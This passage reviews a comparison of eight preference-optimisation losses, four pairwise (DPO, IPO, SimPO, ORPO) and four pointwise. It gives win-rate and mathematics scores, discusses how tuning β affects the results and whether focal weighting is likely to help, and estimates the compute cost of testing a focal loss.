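Gorbatovski and colleagues designed their study to reduce differences in tuning between losses. They first fine-tuned each chat model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback with each of the eight losses. For most losses they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, but the tuning wasn't perfectly equal. With Llama 3.1 8B, they used only one learning rate for SimPO and fixed the ratio between its target and β. They also skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because scores were already falling.

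Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores. These are DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO. IPO penalises the squared distance from a target margin, and ORPO scores a response by its odds instead of comparing it with a reference model. The other four losses are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. The table gives the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate for each Llama model, the average of the three best settings for the 8B model, and the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on six mathematics benchmarks.

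| Loss | Type | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 8B, best three (%) | Qwen 14B, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
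| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

With the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If these labels were assigned at random, a separation this complete would occur once in 70 assignments. The differences among the pairwise losses were no larger than sampling error. ORPO had the best single setting in that group but the lowest average over its three best settings, so the ranking depended on the measure used.

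A focal factor based on DPO's p leaves the loss pairwise, since p depends only on the margin. Focal DPO would therefore belong to the group in which the choice of loss made little difference. This is indirect evidence that focal weighting would have a small effect.

SimPO's advantage over DPO shrank under this tuning. In the published scores that Gao and colleagues used, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points with Llama-3-8B, 22.0% to 18.2%. With the tuning, it led by 0.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO scored 26.8%, higher than the scores reported for Selective DPO (24.9%), Uni-DPO (23.8%) and AMaPO (26.4%) with the base version of Llama-3-8B. Llama 3.1 is a newer model and the recipes differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that tuning alone could improve DPO baselines near 18%.

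Much of that room may come from tuning β. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, and adding and tuning one raised their win rates with the 8B model by 3.5 and 8.3 points over versions whose learning rate was already tuned. DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B, both below the 0.01 used for Mistral in the FocalPO paper. This supports the earlier concern that β should be retuned for each direction of weighting.

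These smaller values of β also flatten DPO's weighting more than in the FocalPO example. With β = 0.003, a pair that training has moved 100 units of log-probability against its label gets only 1.35 times the weight of one moved 100 units towards it. Adding a focal factor with γ = 2 would raise the ratio to 2.2, and IPO at its best setting gives 1.5. Real ratios could be higher, because a small β also allows larger movements.

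Differences between losses also depended on the model and the task. They were small for the 3B model, and on the simpler task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up capacity adjusting each prompt's average score, which matters only when the task is hard for the model but still within its ability. They found the same pattern in tiny artificial networks, where the gap was clearest at an intermediate size. If this is right, a comparison on one model can miss a real difference between losses or exaggerate a small one.

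The study is independent of the FocalPO, Uni-DPO and AMaPO teams, but all five of its researchers also worked on F-GRPO, which uses focal weighting too. The study took about 651 GPU-days. Adding one focal loss for one model would take far less compute. At three to six hours on eight GPUs per run, a grid of six β values and four learning rates would take 24 to 48 GPU-days for a fixed γ. Testing three values of γ would triple that, and DPO would then need a search of the same size.
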